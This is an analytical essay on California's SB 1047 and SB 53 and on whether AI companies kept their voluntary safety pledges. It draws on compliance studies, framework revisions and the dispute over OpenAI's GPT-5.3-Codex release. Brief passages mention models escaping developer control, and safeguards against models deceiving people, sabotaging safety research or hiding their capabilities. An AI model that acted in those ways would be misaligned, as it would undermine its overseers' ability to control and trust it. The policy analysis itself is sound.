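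Anthropic agreed with much of Wiener's position. It wrote that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, and that developers should have a safety plan, be honest about it and have a reason to make it work. It called these ideas the bill's "safety core" and described the bill's protocols as "broadly similar in spirit" to the frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul.

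Anthropic's main objection was to pre-harm enforcement, which means legal action against a company for breaking a rule before anyone has been hurt. The version Anthropic read required safety protocols to meet certain standards and let the state sue if they did not. Anthropic thought this might suit a mature industry with established practices, but it considered AI safety still a subject of original research. It saw "a substantial risk" that the bill and state agencies would be wrong about what prevents catastrophes.

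Anthropic used its own framework as evidence. Its leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months writing and refining the policy, but found many ambiguities when the company first applied it to a product launch. Training could also take months, so describing every later test in reproducible detail before training began was impractical. If the people who wrote a policy could not foresee how it would work in practice, a state agency writing rules for several companies might well do worse.

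Anthropic did have an interest in the outcome, since the bill would have regulated it and it was asking for more freedom to set its own rules. But its proposal also included liability that neither pledge contained. The proposal had three parts:

1. Developers of models costing more than $100 million would have to publish a protocol, but the state would not prescribe or enforce its contents.
2. Before any harm, the state would mainly enforce honesty, by making sure that companies published their protocols and did not misrepresent how they followed them.
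3. After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if its protocol had fallen short of best practices or relevant standards in a way that materially contributed, even if someone else had misused the model.

To justify the third part, Anthropic compared an AI model with a laptop. A court would not blame a laptop's manufacturer if a terrorist used it to plan an attack, because the manufacturer could not realistically have prevented it. Anthropic argued that AI developers can train a model to refuse to help, so they have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

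The first two parts would have come closer than SB 1047 to making the Seoul promise binding without changing anything else. A company would still have decided what its framework contained, and the law would have required it to have a framework and tell the truth about it.

Anthropic called its approach "deterrence", which depends on the developer having enough money to lose. Suppose a company worth $5 billion faces a 1 percent chance that its model will cause $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $50 million. Liability would give it no financial reason to spend more than $50 million on prevention, even when spending several times as much would be worthwhile for everyone else.

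Anthropic suggested that the approach should appeal to companies that doubted the risks, since they could choose not to guard against them, "though they do so at their own peril". In a catastrophe, however, most of the harm would fall on other people. Anthropic partly addressed this problem in its August letter by mentioning insurance rules and private regulators as other ways to create incentives, but it did not develop either idea.

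Although Anthropic emphasized liability, its detailed list of changes would have let the state act before a catastrophe against a company that failed to "develop, publish, or implement" a protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. The word "implement" made this broader than a duty to be honest, because a company that openly admitted skipping one of its own tests would still have failed to implement its protocol.

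### What legislators changed in August

The bill left the Appropriations Committee on 15 August with changes that followed discussions with industry, according to Tech Policy Press's bill tracker. Four of the changes affected enforcement.

The Frontier Model Division, a new state body, would have issued guidance, accredited auditors, charged developers fees and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. The amendments removed it from the bill. The existing Government Operations Agency would instead have set the rules for auditors and updated the computing thresholds, with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models approving its regulations. Anthropic had complained that the new agencies lacked experience of building frontier models. But a judge would have had no more experience, and the change deprived the Attorney General of a specialist adviser.

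CalChamber objected in April to the threat of perjury, arguing that the certainty required of developers was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". Wiener replied in July that perjury meant knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake or a wrong prediction would not count. He was right, but an executive might still have hesitated to swear to something so uncertain. The enrolled bill required only a signed statement.

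The old standard, "reasonable assurance", required a developer to be confident enough about the result, while its replacement, "reasonable care", concerned what the developer did. A developer that runs every test experts recommend and gets inconclusive results may have taken reasonable care, but it could hardly claim to have reasonable assurance.

The amendments limited civil penalties against developers to violations that caused harm or threatened public safety, but the Attorney General could still seek an injunction for any violation.

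Anthropic thought the new version was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". A comparison of its July requests with the enrolled bill supports that description.

| Anthropic's request in July | What the enrolled bill did |
|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm to a few specified failures | Partly: limited developers' penalties but not injunctions |
| Make the protocol's quality a factor in reasonable care | Yes |
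| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but gave some of its powers to another agency |
| Remove references to perjury and criminal penalties | Yes |
| Remove the rules on uniform pricing | Yes |
| Remove identity checks on cloud computing customers | No |
| Limit whistleblower protection and exclude contractors | No |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | No: kept 72 hours |
| Ask for less reproducible detail about tests | Partly: required it "as and when reasonably possible" |
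| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage of a few copies | Mentioned neither |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever was greater | Partly: used $10 million |
| Exclude authorised military and intelligence operations from critical harm | No, but exempted duties that conflicted with federal contracts |
| Remove the general category of comparable grave harms | No |

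In its August letter, Anthropic described injunctions as "substantially narrower than previous pre-harm enforcement" but "still a vector for overreach". It also worried about the annual audits. Auditors would have checked compliance with all of section 22603, including its reasonable-care requirements, so a private firm would have had to judge whether a developer was careful enough before anything had gone wrong. The developer would not have had to follow the auditor's recommendations, but the Government Operations Agency could have issued binding rules for auditors.

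Anthropic's best understanding was that this arrangement would not lead to unnecessary enforcement, although it found the wording ambiguous. It expected the remaining burdens to be manageable if the state used its powers judiciously. But the Attorney General would have decided when to sue, and a later one might have been less restrained.

Anthropic concluded in its letter that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain. It had stopped opposing the bill, but did not use the letter to ask Newsom to sign it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, signed the letter the day before the last amendments, so Anthropic's assessment was of the 19 August text.

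### Three violations under the enrolled bill

A hypothetical company that has signed the Seoul commitments spends $500 million on computing power to train a model and releases the model after the bill's penalties take effect.

In the simplest case, the company writes and follows a good protocol but never publishes it. This would break section 22603, which required publication before training began. The Attorney General would notice because the company also had to send that office a copy. There would be no civil penalty, since nobody has been hurt and nothing threatens public safety, but the Attorney General could ask a court to order publication and make the company pay the state's legal costs. If the company ignored the order, it would be in contempt of court.

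The company would also have broken its Seoul promise to publish a framework, but no one could have obtained such an order based on that promise alone. In this case SB 1047 would have made an existing promise enforceable, much as Wiener claimed. Anthropic's July proposal would also have allowed the state to act.

Now suppose the company does publish its protocol, which includes a test of whether a small amount of further training makes the model better at designing pathogens. The company skips the test to release the model two weeks earlier, and no harm follows. The company has still failed to implement its protocol as written. The Attorney General might learn of this from the auditor, a whistleblower or the company's test records.

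The Attorney General could win a civil penalty only by showing that skipping the test created an imminent threat, which would be difficult without knowing what the test would have found. The more likely remedy is an order to run the test. The Attorney General could also ask the court to suspend access to the model until the results were in, and the judge would have to weigh the possible danger against the harm that suspending access would do to the company and its customers.

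Anthropic's proposal would also have let the state act here, because the company failed to implement its own protocol. Consumer protection law might also apply if the company had told customers that it ran this test on every model. The disagreement over enforcement before harm matters more if the company never put the test in its protocol. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General argue, before any harm occurred, that a protocol without the test fell short of reasonable care, whereas Anthropic's proposal would have required the state to accept the company's choice unless a catastrophic risk was imminent.

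Finally, suppose the company skips the test in its protocol, and a year later a group trains the model a little further and uses it to make a biological weapon that kills 200 people. The Attorney General would still have to show that the violation caused the deaths. If experts testified that the test would have revealed the danger and that a known safeguard would have stopped the group, the case would be strong. If the test would have found nothing, the company would have a good defense against the penalty claim, though skipping the test would count against it when the court judged whether it had taken reasonable care.

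If the Attorney General won, the penalty for a first violation could reach $50 million. If the court also set damages at $5 million for each death, the company would owe another $1 billion. An email from an executive ordering staff to skip the test because it might delay the release could support a claim for punitive damages. The victims' families could also sue under ordinary law, and the company might not have enough money to pay everyone.

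## Whether companies kept their pledges without a law

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which left the pledges without its legal backing. Wiener had predicted that they would weaken as companies changed leaders and faced new competitors, and there is now enough evidence to check his prediction.

Evidence from 2025 onward is a less clean test of voluntary pledges because laws requiring safety frameworks were coming or already in force. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, noted that five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Companies that behaved well late in the period may have been preparing for those laws, so the earlier evidence better shows what pledges achieve on their own.

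### What the White House signatories could show

The fullest check on the White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored all sixteen signatories on what each had made public by 31 December 2024, three months after the veto.

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the pledges. One indicator, for example, is whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got the point for an indicator only if its own public documents showed that it had met it. Press reports and leaks did not count.

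Two researchers, both of whom had studied the pledges closely, separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator using the same documents. They agreed on 363, or 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple did worst, with four, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for the separate commitments vary widely:

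| Commitment | Average score | Companies with full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | 92% | 14 |
| Public reporting | 64% | Anthropic |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Google |
| Information sharing | 53% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | None |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | None, or Palantir |

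The watermarking figure overstates the companies' compliance. Eight of them received all four points automatically because they made no audio or image models to watermark, which added 13 percentage points to each one's total. Among the eight that made such models, the average was 84 percent.

The paper has two figures for weight security because it scores Palantir inconsistently. The introduction gives an average of 17 percent and lists Palantir among eleven companies with no points, while a chart gives Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 22.9 percent. Either average is the lowest of the eight.

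The study measures only public disclosure, so a company with a low score here may still have protected its weights. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish how they were keeping their pledges, and they have decent reasons to say little about security. Some companies that scored zero hardly develop models, as Wang and colleagues point out, so they may have had few weights to protect.

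Public reporting is different, because a company that doesn't publish hasn't done what it promised. Only five of the sixteen companies had published safety evaluations of their flagship models: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But some of the other eleven may not have broken the July 2023 pledge, because it covers only models more powerful than the industry's best, and the study scored each company's flagship regardless of how powerful it was.

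The red-teaming results are the most relevant to the argument over SB 1047, since Wiener had said the bill asked large labs to do the testing they had already committed to. Seven companies could show internal red-teaming, and eight could show that outsiders had taken part. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had tested every area the pledge lists.

However, the companies SB 1047 targeted scored much higher than average. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had the six highest scores, each with at least two-thirds of the points. The original seven signatories averaged 69 percent, against 45 percent for the eight that joined in September 2023. A supporter of voluntary pledges could fairly say that the firms closest to building dangerous models were also the ones doing most of what they had promised.

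Meta and Salesforce disagreed with the researchers about what they had promised, and nobody had the authority to settle either dispute. Meta claimed to have met its commitment to share information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing beyond public disclosure. Salesforce pointed to its scheme for rewarding people who find security flaws, but nothing in the scheme's description indicated that it covered AI systems.

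### Who published a safety framework

The main Seoul promise is easier to check, because a company has either published a safety framework or it hasn't. The deadline was the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. An early version of the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from around that date, and a later version together give this picture of the twenty signatories:

| Framework | Original sixteen signatories | Later signatories |
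|---|---|---|
| Published around the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic |
| Draft at the deadline, final version later | xAI | |
| Published after the early list | | Nvidia |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung | |
| None | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Nine of the original sixteen companies had a finished framework around the deadline, or ten if xAI's draft counts. Nvidia had signed the pledge only that month, and METR was already counting Nvidia's document in March.

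METR still counted twelve published policies in December 2025. It listed separately IBM's summary of its existing practices and Samsung's framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) was stricter and counted eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, as having failed to honour the commitment.

The July 2026 index, which covers evidence up to 3 June, confirms that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had not published a framework. It also calls for Mistral to publish a full one. By 3 June, both companies were almost sixteen months late.

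### What the frameworks contain

Publishing a document was only part of the Seoul commitment. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that campaigns on AI companies' conduct, graded the sixteen original signatories nine days after the deadline. It concluded that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Meta and xAI were among the ten, even though both had published a document. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

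Under the Seoul text, companies are to commit not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve published policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Six policies had both. Amazon, Naver and xAI had only conditions for halting deployment, Magic and Nvidia had only conditions for halting development, and Cohere had neither.

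That leaves six companies with both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They are less than a third of the twenty signatories, and the count predates Anthropic's 2026 revision. METR described what the policies had in common but did not judge compliance. The Seoul text required each signatory to set out the processes it would follow, which weakens any argument that a company made this promise by signing and had no need to repeat it. Cohere's framework, for example, did not specify what would make Cohere stop.

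Reviewers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, assessed the twelve documents in more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

Those scores are weaker evidence that companies broke their pledges than they seem, because no company had promised in Seoul to manage risk like a nuclear operator. The more informative figure is 54 percent, which a company would have scored by copying the best practice on each criterion from its competitors' frameworks. A company could therefore have scored three times the median using only measures that some AI company had already adopted.

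The SaferAI reviewers also scored every company below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Companies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms, and most left themselves discretion over whether to pause. Under the Seoul text, it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds, but only the company can do so if a threshold is the point at which risk stops being "acceptable".

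### Are the scores getting worse?

Low compliance is not the same as erosion. To test Wiener's prediction properly, we need to see the same companies scored more than once.

The Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts grades AI companies on safety twice a year. Between the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, and the July 2026 edition, the overall score fell for seven of the eight companies that appeared in both and rose only for Meta. Most of the falls were tiny. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score went from 2.31 to 2.28 on a scale that runs to 4.3. xAI fell much further, from 1.17 to 0.65, and so did DeepSeek, which had made neither pledge.

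In between, the institute had also added two indicators, one on safety incidents and one on military use, so part of the decline may reflect the change in what it measured. On safety frameworks alone, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba rose while Google DeepMind and xAI fell.

The judges were not neutral about the subject. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. The institute had also supported SB 1047, and panellist Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which co-sponsored the bill. I trust the panel's factual findings, such as which companies have no framework, more than the exact grades.

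Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores how open developers are about their models, also found movement in both directions. Among six companies scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI dropped from first and second place in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025, while AI21 and Anthropic took the top two places. These rankings don't show how much any company's openness changed, but they do suggest that competition doesn't push every company the same way.

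### Late reports and missing frameworks

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, and published a short one about three weeks later. Critics said this broke its pledges to report on new models. Google answered that the first release was experimental, that it had tested the model, and that it would publish the documentation with general release. When British parliamentarians took up the complaint that August, Google replied that it was meeting its commitments.

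The White House text covers public releases and makes no exception for experimental ones, so the "experimental" label is a poor excuse. But neither pledge sets a deadline for publishing, and Google did publish, so it is fairer to call the report late than the promise broken. The delay still mattered, because for three weeks people could use the model while outsiders had no test results to question.

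xAI has a weaker defence. Its February 2025 draft dealt with future models and said that an updated version would follow within three months, but xAI did not publish the final version until August. In July it had released Grok 4, also without a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, its safety adviser, said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and the company published a report the following month.

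The finished framework has a more serious gap. According to the July 2026 index, it has no procedure linking a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about deployment. The Seoul signatories promised "explicit processes" for that situation.

Mistral disputed the index as a whole. It told Axios that the approach penalises companies like itself, which publish their models' weights and let customers add the safety controls they need. It said it is also risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone.

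That is a reasonable objection to some of the grading, but it does not explain Mistral's missing framework. The Seoul commitments do not exempt companies that release model weights, and Meta and Nvidia have both released weights and published frameworks. If Mistral thinks customers should handle most of the risk, it could have said so in the framework it promised.

### Promises the companies rewrote

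According to the July 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause on their own if they approached their danger thresholds. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors did. The details differ between OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under its basic rule, as METR quotes it, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risk. But the new version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

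OpenAI reasoned that a rival's release can change how much danger OpenAI's own model adds. If a competitor has already released an unfiltered model that helps novices make a pathogen, a second model with the same ability and a good filter adds little danger, and holding it back protects almost nobody. OpenAI attached conditions to the adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

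The SaferAI reviewers warned that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the whole industry. When several companies do this, each can stay slightly more careful than the least careful one and still end up far less careful than when it started.

Anthropic's change went further. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023 to version 3.4 in 2026. In the first, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

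Anthropic argued that stopping alone would not make anyone safer if less careful developers carried on. This is a serious argument, because a pause by one company may hand the lead to another. But the same was true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and a pledge to pause only when a company is comfortably ahead does not apply when pausing is hardest.

These revisions are the best evidence for Wiener's prediction that competitive pressure would change the promises. In both cases, the company mentioned competitors when explaining the change.

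### Did the Seoul text allow it?

The Seoul commitments, according to AGORA's copy, allow signatories' approaches to meeting the agreed outcomes to "evolve" because the science is still developing, provided the signatories are open about the changes and publicly give their reasons.

How much a company may change depends on what counts as an "approach". On a narrow reading, it may change how it tests, where it sets a threshold or which safeguards it uses, but not the promise not to develop or deploy a model above its thresholds. On a broad reading, that promise can change too, because a phrase in brackets describes the approaches as those "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", and the promise is in paragraph IV.

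The narrow reading seems better to me. The text says organisations "commit" to stopping "in the extreme", and a promise that a company may drop by explaining why is hardly a commitment. But the drafters could have said plainly that paragraph IV was fixed, and they didn't.

OpenAI's clause can fit even the narrow reading. Signatories may define their thresholds using estimates of risk and "other relevant risk factors", which arguably include what rivals have already released. If OpenAI concluded that a model's added risk was below its threshold, releasing it would be consistent with the text.

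Anthropic's change is harder to reconcile with the Seoul text. A company's lead over its competitors has no bearing on whether its model is dangerous. Suppose Anthropic judged that a model in training was above its threshold and that no safeguard would bring it below, but a rival was only a month behind. The Seoul text would require Anthropic to stop developing the model, but the 2026 policy, as Semafor described it, would not. Anthropic could avoid the conflict by raising the threshold and explaining why, which the Seoul text allows, but it would then be saying that the risk was tolerable.

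Anthropic at least made the change publicly. The SaferAI reviewers found other revisions that weakened commitments without clear justification, and without a change log that would help outsiders distinguish real improvements from weakened commitments. The only condition the Seoul text clearly places on revisions is that companies publish their reasons. An unannounced edit to a minor clause may therefore be a clearer breach than openly abandoning a major commitment.

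### Restraint without a legal order

Companies also did much that no law required. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, examine their models directly. Wang and colleagues counted those agreements as keeping the promise to share information with government. Anthropic set up a web page that lists each of its commitments alongside what it has done. In the July 2026 index, OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment and was praised for strong outside testing.

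Anthropic and G42 also promised to hire outsiders to check whether they were following their own frameworks, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). The Seoul text did not require this.

In the most striking case, Anthropic restricted Mythos to vetted organisations in April 2026. According to the July index, Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown security holes in nearly every major operating system and browser, and it could write working attacks without human help, in some runs for less than $50.

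Anthropic restricted Mythos two months after dropping its pledge to pause, so we should be cautious about predicting a company's behaviour from a revised promise. A company can hold a model back without having promised to, or break a promise it never revised. Outsiders can also infer little from one good decision. Anthropic did not stop development, and vetted organisations could still use the model, so the restriction was a smaller sacrifice than a full pause would have been. Nobody outside the company can say whether it would have done the same if a rival had been about to release something similar.

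In June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to order the company to suspend it, citing national security. Anthropic had judged its safeguards good enough, but the government overruled it with a legal order that didn't rely on any pledge. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

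Around the same time, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the index, all these statements came with heavy conditions. Several well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, would have to stop at the same time on terms that others could verify, and none of the companies offered to go first. The proposals also did not specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide when to end it. They are much less demanding than the Seoul promise, in which each company committed itself without waiting for the others.

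### Which failures a law could have cured

In these cases, some companies broke a pledge, some may have kept pledges that nobody can check, and others changed what they had pledged. SB 1047 would have dealt with each problem differently.

A court can easily fix a missing framework, and under SB 1047 the Attorney General could have asked for an order to publish one. But the bill probably would not have covered most of the companies without frameworks, because the only models that CSIS listed above the bill's computing threshold came from xAI and OpenAI. The bill could have covered xAI, whose framework was late and incomplete, if Grok 4 also met the cost threshold.

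SB 1047 would not have helped with late reports like Google's. The version the legislature passed did not require developers to publish test results, and Google's report came out before a compliance statement would have been due.

A statute had the most to offer where outsiders could not check whether companies kept their promises. For example, public documents cannot show whether a company that says nothing about securing its model weights is careless or discreet. The bill's annual auditor could have found out, and the Attorney General could have read the auditor's report. The bill would also have required safety protocols to be written so that a third party could tell whether the developer had followed them, which would have ruled out many of the vague thresholds that SaferAI criticised. These provisions went well beyond attaching a penalty to existing promises, because the companies had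 never promised to let anyone check their compliance.

Whether a law can stop companies from revising their pledges depends on what it requires. A law that only required companies to follow their own frameworks would have let OpenAI and Anthropic rewrite them and then follow the new versions. Anthropic's 2024 proposal would mostly have worked this way. SB 1047 also let developers change their protocols and, unlike the Seoul text, did not call for an explanation.

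A developer could not have changed the bill's ban on releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk. OpenAI could have told a court that a rival had already released something worse, and the court could have considered that without having to excuse the release. But the pledge whose loss the bill's supporters had most reason to regret, which Anthropic dropped in 2026, was about developing models. SB 1047 never expressly required a company to stop training a dangerous model, so it would probably not have saved that pledge.

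## What later laws show about turning pledges into duties

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so nobody knows how its duties would have worked in practice. Wiener's next bill, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), allows a partial test because it requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

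SB 53 is more clearly linked to the pledges than SB 1047, whose findings did not mention companies' promises. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lawmakers found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them were reporting enough to protect the public.

### What SB 53 requires

Most of the duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The operations include any later training the developer does on the same model. The definition no longer depends on the cost of training.

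The law is about "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A large frontier developer has to:

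1. Publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including its risk thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased models.
2. Follow that framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification.
3. Publish a report by the day it releases a new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part.
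4. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.
5. Report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.
6. Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework, although the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

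The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Nobody else can sue over these duties, as the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains, although employees can sue over retaliation. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a company with a huge model and little revenue must still report incidents and tell the truth, but the clause sets no fine if it doesn't.

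### Which SB 1047 duties survived

| Subject | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish before training, then follow | Publish, then follow |
| Standard of conduct | Reasonable care, and no release at unreasonable risk | None |
| Test results | Record and keep | Publish a summary at release |
| Changes to the plan | Publish | Publish with a justification |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours, even without harm | Report within 15 days, mostly only after harm |
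| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Full shutdown | Required capability | None |
| Signed compliance statement | Every year | None |
| Checks on computing customers | Required | None |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10 percent of the cost of training compute | $1 million |
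| When fines apply | After harm or an imminent threat | After any listed violation |
| Court orders for the Attorney General | Expressly available | Not mentioned |

Shortly before SB 53 passed, amendments removed independent audits due to start in 2030, excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

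For a model that cost $500 million in computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $50 million for a first violation, 50 times the SB 53 maximum. But the SB 53 fine is easier to obtain because it doesn't depend on harm or an imminent threat. A company can be fined as soon as it fails to publish its framework.

Most of what the legislators dropped from SB 1047, including the audits, the shutdown capability and the customer checks, had no equivalent in the pledges. SB 53 also includes the White House promise to publish test results and the Seoul promise to explain changes, both of which SB 1047 left out. SB 53 therefore follows the pledges more closely than SB 1047 did, although Wiener first said that SB 1047 codified them.

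### A duty the company writes for itself

SB 1047 would have required reasonable care, so a court could have expected more of a company than it had promised. When a law instead requires a company to follow its own framework, a judge only needs to determine what the company wrote and whether the company followed it.

A company that promises six weeks of testing by outside biologists and stops after two has violated SB 53, even if two weeks was plenty. Another company with a similar model that promises two weeks and completes them has complied, even if every competitor tests for three months. Only SB 1047 would have let the state ask whether the second company's plan was good enough.

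The SB 53 duty is a purer form of codification because it penalizes companies for breaking promises whose content they set themselves. The Assembly committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose, but requires them to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

Even so, SB 53 leaves out the hardest promise made in Seoul, which was to stop when a model's risks stay above the company's thresholds. The law requires a company to describe how it sets thresholds and how it reviews its safeguards before deployment, but a company can comply in full with a framework that has no stopping rule.

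The law also binds a different group of companies from those that signed the Seoul pledges. A large enough developer has to comply even if it signed nothing, while a signatory with less than $500 million in revenue has no legal duty to publish a framework.

SB 53 resembles what Anthropic proposed in 2024, but without the liability after a catastrophe. The bill "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems", according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener.

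### How companies responded in 2025

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. It wrote that the bill's requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and contrasted them with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Anthropic was thus making Wiener's codification argument for SB 53 while denying that it had applied to SB 1047.

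Like Wiener, Anthropic also argued that without a law, companies "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety programmes to compete. It asked for more than SB 53 contained, including more detail about tests and a power for regulators to update the rules. A company can therefore accept some duties beyond its promises, and Anthropic's complaint about SB 1047 was never simply that the bill made pledges enforceable.

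OpenAI wanted other commitments to count instead. On 11 August 2025, Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they signed the European Union's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency (*Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, 2025). The Code is a voluntary way for AI companies to show that they meet the EU's AI Act. Lehane wrote that the Code already created requirements similar to many that California was considering, and that federal agencies could run tests involving sensitive information that a state could not.

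Avoiding duplication is a reasonable aim, but under the proposal a company could have complied with California's rules just by signing a document. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the Code and had already committed to federal testing, so it would have complied from the first day. Californians would also have learned less, because companies' disclosures under the EU's law go privately to a government agency, as Wiener's office pointed out.

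SB 53 gave OpenAI a small part of what it asked for. The law lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal standard in place of California's incident-reporting rules if that standard is at least as strict. A company that then fails to meet the federal standard violates SB 53. The law does not accept the EU Code as a substitute, and it allows no substitute for the duty to publish a framework.

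People still disagree about whether OpenAI opposed SB 53. The Decoder reported that Jason Kwon said the company had only submitted comments on "harmonization with other standards", whereas Fortune (2026) wrote that it had lobbied against the bill. Lehane's letter never names SB 53, which fits Kwon's account, but its proposal would have left the bill with little effect on OpenAI.

Two Seoul signatories refused all or part of the EU Code in the summer of 2025. Meta declined to sign, citing legal uncertainty, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta had signed both earlier pledges, so it was evidently more cautious about a voluntary text that a regulator would use. But the Code also covers copyright and transparency, so neither refusal was purely about safety promises.

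The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade associations opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. They called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also objected that the revenue threshold left out small developers of powerful models, citing DeepSeek. In 2024 the Chamber had attacked SB 1047 for holding companies to vague standards. SB 53 let companies write most of the standards themselves, but the associations still resisted the fines, so at least part of the industry's objection was to enforcement itself.

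### The first alleged violation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. In the model's system card, which describes its tests and safeguards, OpenAI wrote that this was the first launch it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, but that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached that level.

Within days, the Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul frameworks, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

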